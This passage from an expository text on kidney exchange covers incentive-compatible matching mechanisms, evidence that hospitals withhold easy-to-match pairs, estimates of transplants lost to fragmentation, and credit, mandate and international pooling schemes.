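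Ashlagi and colleagues propose Mix-and-Match, a DSIC mechanism for two-way swaps that guarantees at least half the maximum number of swaps, averaged over its coin tosses. It makes as many swaps as possible within each hospital, then assigns each hospital to one of two groups by coin toss and allows swaps between hospitals only if they are in different groups. A variant called Max-IR drops the groups and is not DSIC. They simulated both mechanisms, with the following results for ten hospitals with 30 pairs each.

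| Mechanism and behaviour | Share of maximum | Cases in which a given hospital gains by withholding its internal matches |
|---|---|---|
| Largest matching, all pairs submitted | 100% | 72% |
| Max-IR, all pairs submitted | 95% | 22% |
| Largest matching, internal matches withheld | 91% | – |
| Mix-and-Match | 85% | 0% |

In every simulation with four or more hospitals, Mix-and-Match produced fewer transplants than a platform whose hospitals all withheld their internal matches. Enforcing DSIC therefore lost more transplants than the withholding it was meant to prevent, although strategic hospitals might not withhold in exactly this way. Max-IR's 5% loss comes from making as many swaps as possible inside each hospital, which IR does not require. With two-way swaps, IR alone causes no loss.

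Ashlagi and Roth relax DSIC to an approximate form of BIC. Their *Bonus Mechanism* gives hospitals that submit valuable pairs better chances for their other patients. In their example, a hospital has one A-O pair and two O-A pairs, and can match the A-O pair with either of the others. The mechanism guarantees one O-A pair a transplant but still gives the hospital two lottery tickets, as if neither O-A pair had a place yet. The hospital expects 2.60 transplants if it submits all three pairs and 2.53 if it withholds the A-O pair.

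In large pools, a hospital can gain at most a negligible amount by hiding pairs if the others submit all of theirs, and the loss is again about one transplant per hundred pairs. This theorem needs a stricter limit on hospital size. In simulations, hospitals with up to at least 30 pairs met that limit. As with the bridge and the two-item auctions, most of the loss comes from requiring DSIC instead of BIC.

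A hospital may also find it hard to work out which pairs to hide. The survey *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) reports that finding the best choice takes polynomial time with two-way swaps but is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete with longer cycles. Computer scientists believe $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The survey also describes *rejection-proof* mechanisms, under which a hospital never gains transplants for its patients by refusing an exchange the platform proposes.

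### What the transplant records show

Agarwal and colleagues combined records of every US kidney transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014 with records from the three largest exchange platforms. Hospitals arranged 62% of exchange transplants internally, without these platforms. Only 41% of the hospitals that carried out exchanges used the National Kidney Registry (NKR), and these hospitals arranged 59% of their exchange transplants through it.

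Many internal exchanges used type O donors wastefully. In exchanges within hospitals, 22.8% of type O kidneys went to patients with other blood types, compared with 6.5% at the NKR. About half of these NKR transplants, but almost none of the internal ones, went to patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys, which can justify using a type O donor.

The pairs that hospitals submitted were also hard to match. Only 13.8% of pairs at the NKR had a donor whose blood type was more useful than the one their patient needed, such as a type O donor with a type A patient, while 41.9% were of the opposite kind. This fits the theory that hospitals keep their easy-to-match pairs. But the records do not list the pairs that hospitals kept back, so Agarwal and colleagues could not test the theory directly.

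Their figures do show why a hospital might withhold pairs. A hospital with two A-O pairs that can swap with each other can arrange two transplants itself. At the NKR, each such pair had about a 0.8 probability of being matched, so the hospital would expect only about 1.6 transplants from submitting both. Yet submitting them would increase the platform's total by about 2.7 transplants.

### How many transplants are lost

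To estimate the total loss, Agarwal and colleagues simulated the NKR's daily operations with its actual patients and donors. They set some unknown quantities, such as how often proposed transplants fall through, so that the simulation matched the NKR's results. The simulated platform produced 0.51 transplants per donor at the NKR's size but 0.16 at the median hospital's size, which they estimated at nine donors a year. If all exchanges were as efficient as the NKR's, there would be about 500 more transplants a year. Under more conservative assumptions, the gain is 240, or 30% of the current total.

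This loss is much larger than the 13% in Ashlagi and Roth's simulation, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Agarwal and colleagues include hospitals that stay out because joining is expensive or inconvenient. Of the hospitals that carried out exchanges, only 30% of those performing about 50 kidney transplants a year used the NKR, compared with 80% of those performing about 250. Small hospitals have the fewest internal matches to lose, so a constraint based only on the number of transplants cannot explain their lower participation.

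The constraint can include a hospital's costs. In an illustration by Agarwal and colleagues, submitting a pair costs a hospital \$10,000 and a transplant is worth \$50,000 to it, so the hospital needs an extra 0.2 transplants per pair to be willing to take part. They estimate that poor rewards from the platform account for a loss of 55 to 120 transplants a year, depending on how strongly hospitals respond to rewards, which they could not establish from their data. Better rewards alone would therefore probably recover less than half of the total loss.

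### Credits and mandates

Platforms that operate for years can compensate hospitals with future transplants. Agarwal and colleagues propose giving a hospital points for the transplants that its pairs and donors make possible, and deducting a point for each transplant its patients receive. They estimate that an altruistic type O donor adds 1.74 transplants, but the NKR rewarded the hospital with only 0.93. A pair such as O-A whose patient has few tissue incompatibilities adds about 0.05 transplants, but the hospital received 0.36. The points are promises that carry over to later periods, like the balances in the bank accounts for repeated sales.

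The NKR has since introduced credits, which hospitals gain for registering easy-to-match pairs and lose for registering hard-to-match ones (*Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes*, 2021). *Game theoretical analysis of Kidney Exchange Programs* (2019) describes a credit mechanism that, in theory, satisfies DSIC and reaches the largest possible matching. The mechanism avoids the earlier impossibility result by spreading rewards over many periods, but the paper assumes that each pair stays in the pool for only one period and that the platform knows how many pairs each hospital receives on average.

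A government can instead remove the outside option, as Britain, the Netherlands and Canada do by requiring hospitals to use a single national platform. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a ban on internal exchanges can backfire if hospitals remain free not to submit pairs. In their example, a hospital can match 30% of its pairs internally, the platform can match half, and a transplant is worth \$50,000 to the hospital. Without a ban, the hospital submits its pairs if doing so costs less than \$10,000 per pair. A ban raises this threshold to \$25,000, but above that the hospital stops carrying out exchanges.

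### Exchanges between countries

Countries face the same choice when they pool their patients. Austria and the Czech Republic carried out the first international exchange in 2016, and they search for matches in a joint pool. Spain, Italy and Portugal first match pairs within each country and share only the pairs left unmatched. This protects the number of transplants each country could arrange alone, but it can rule out better combinations, as in the example with four pairs.

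Verma, Rangaraj and colleagues (2020), in *The Operational Impact of Registry size, Cycle length, and Blood Type Distribution*, used data from Indian registries to simulate two registries that matched pairs every three months for six years. Pooling without safeguards increased the total number of transplants in almost every scenario. But when the registries had different blood type distributions, the one with easier-to-match pairs could get fewer transplants than it would have alone.

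They tested two safeguards. One applies IR to each registry's cumulative total, much like the version of ex post IR for repeated sales that adds up gains and losses over all days. The other uses credits to move each registry towards its *Shapley value*, the average number of transplants it adds when registries join the pool in random order. A registry that receives more than its share in one round has to give back some of the surplus later. Both safeguards eliminated the loss, but the easier-to-match registry still gained less than its partner. If it was also larger, its gain could be too small to matter in practice.

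Almost all the harm from unrestricted pooling fell on type O patients in the easier-to-match registry, and in several scenarios they remained somewhat worse off even with the safeguards. A registry can meet a constraint on its total number of transplants while some of its patients lose the transplant they would have had without pooling. A stricter constraint would guarantee a kidney to every patient the registry would have matched alone. Ashlagi and Roth show that their result for large pools of hospitals still holds under this stricter constraint.
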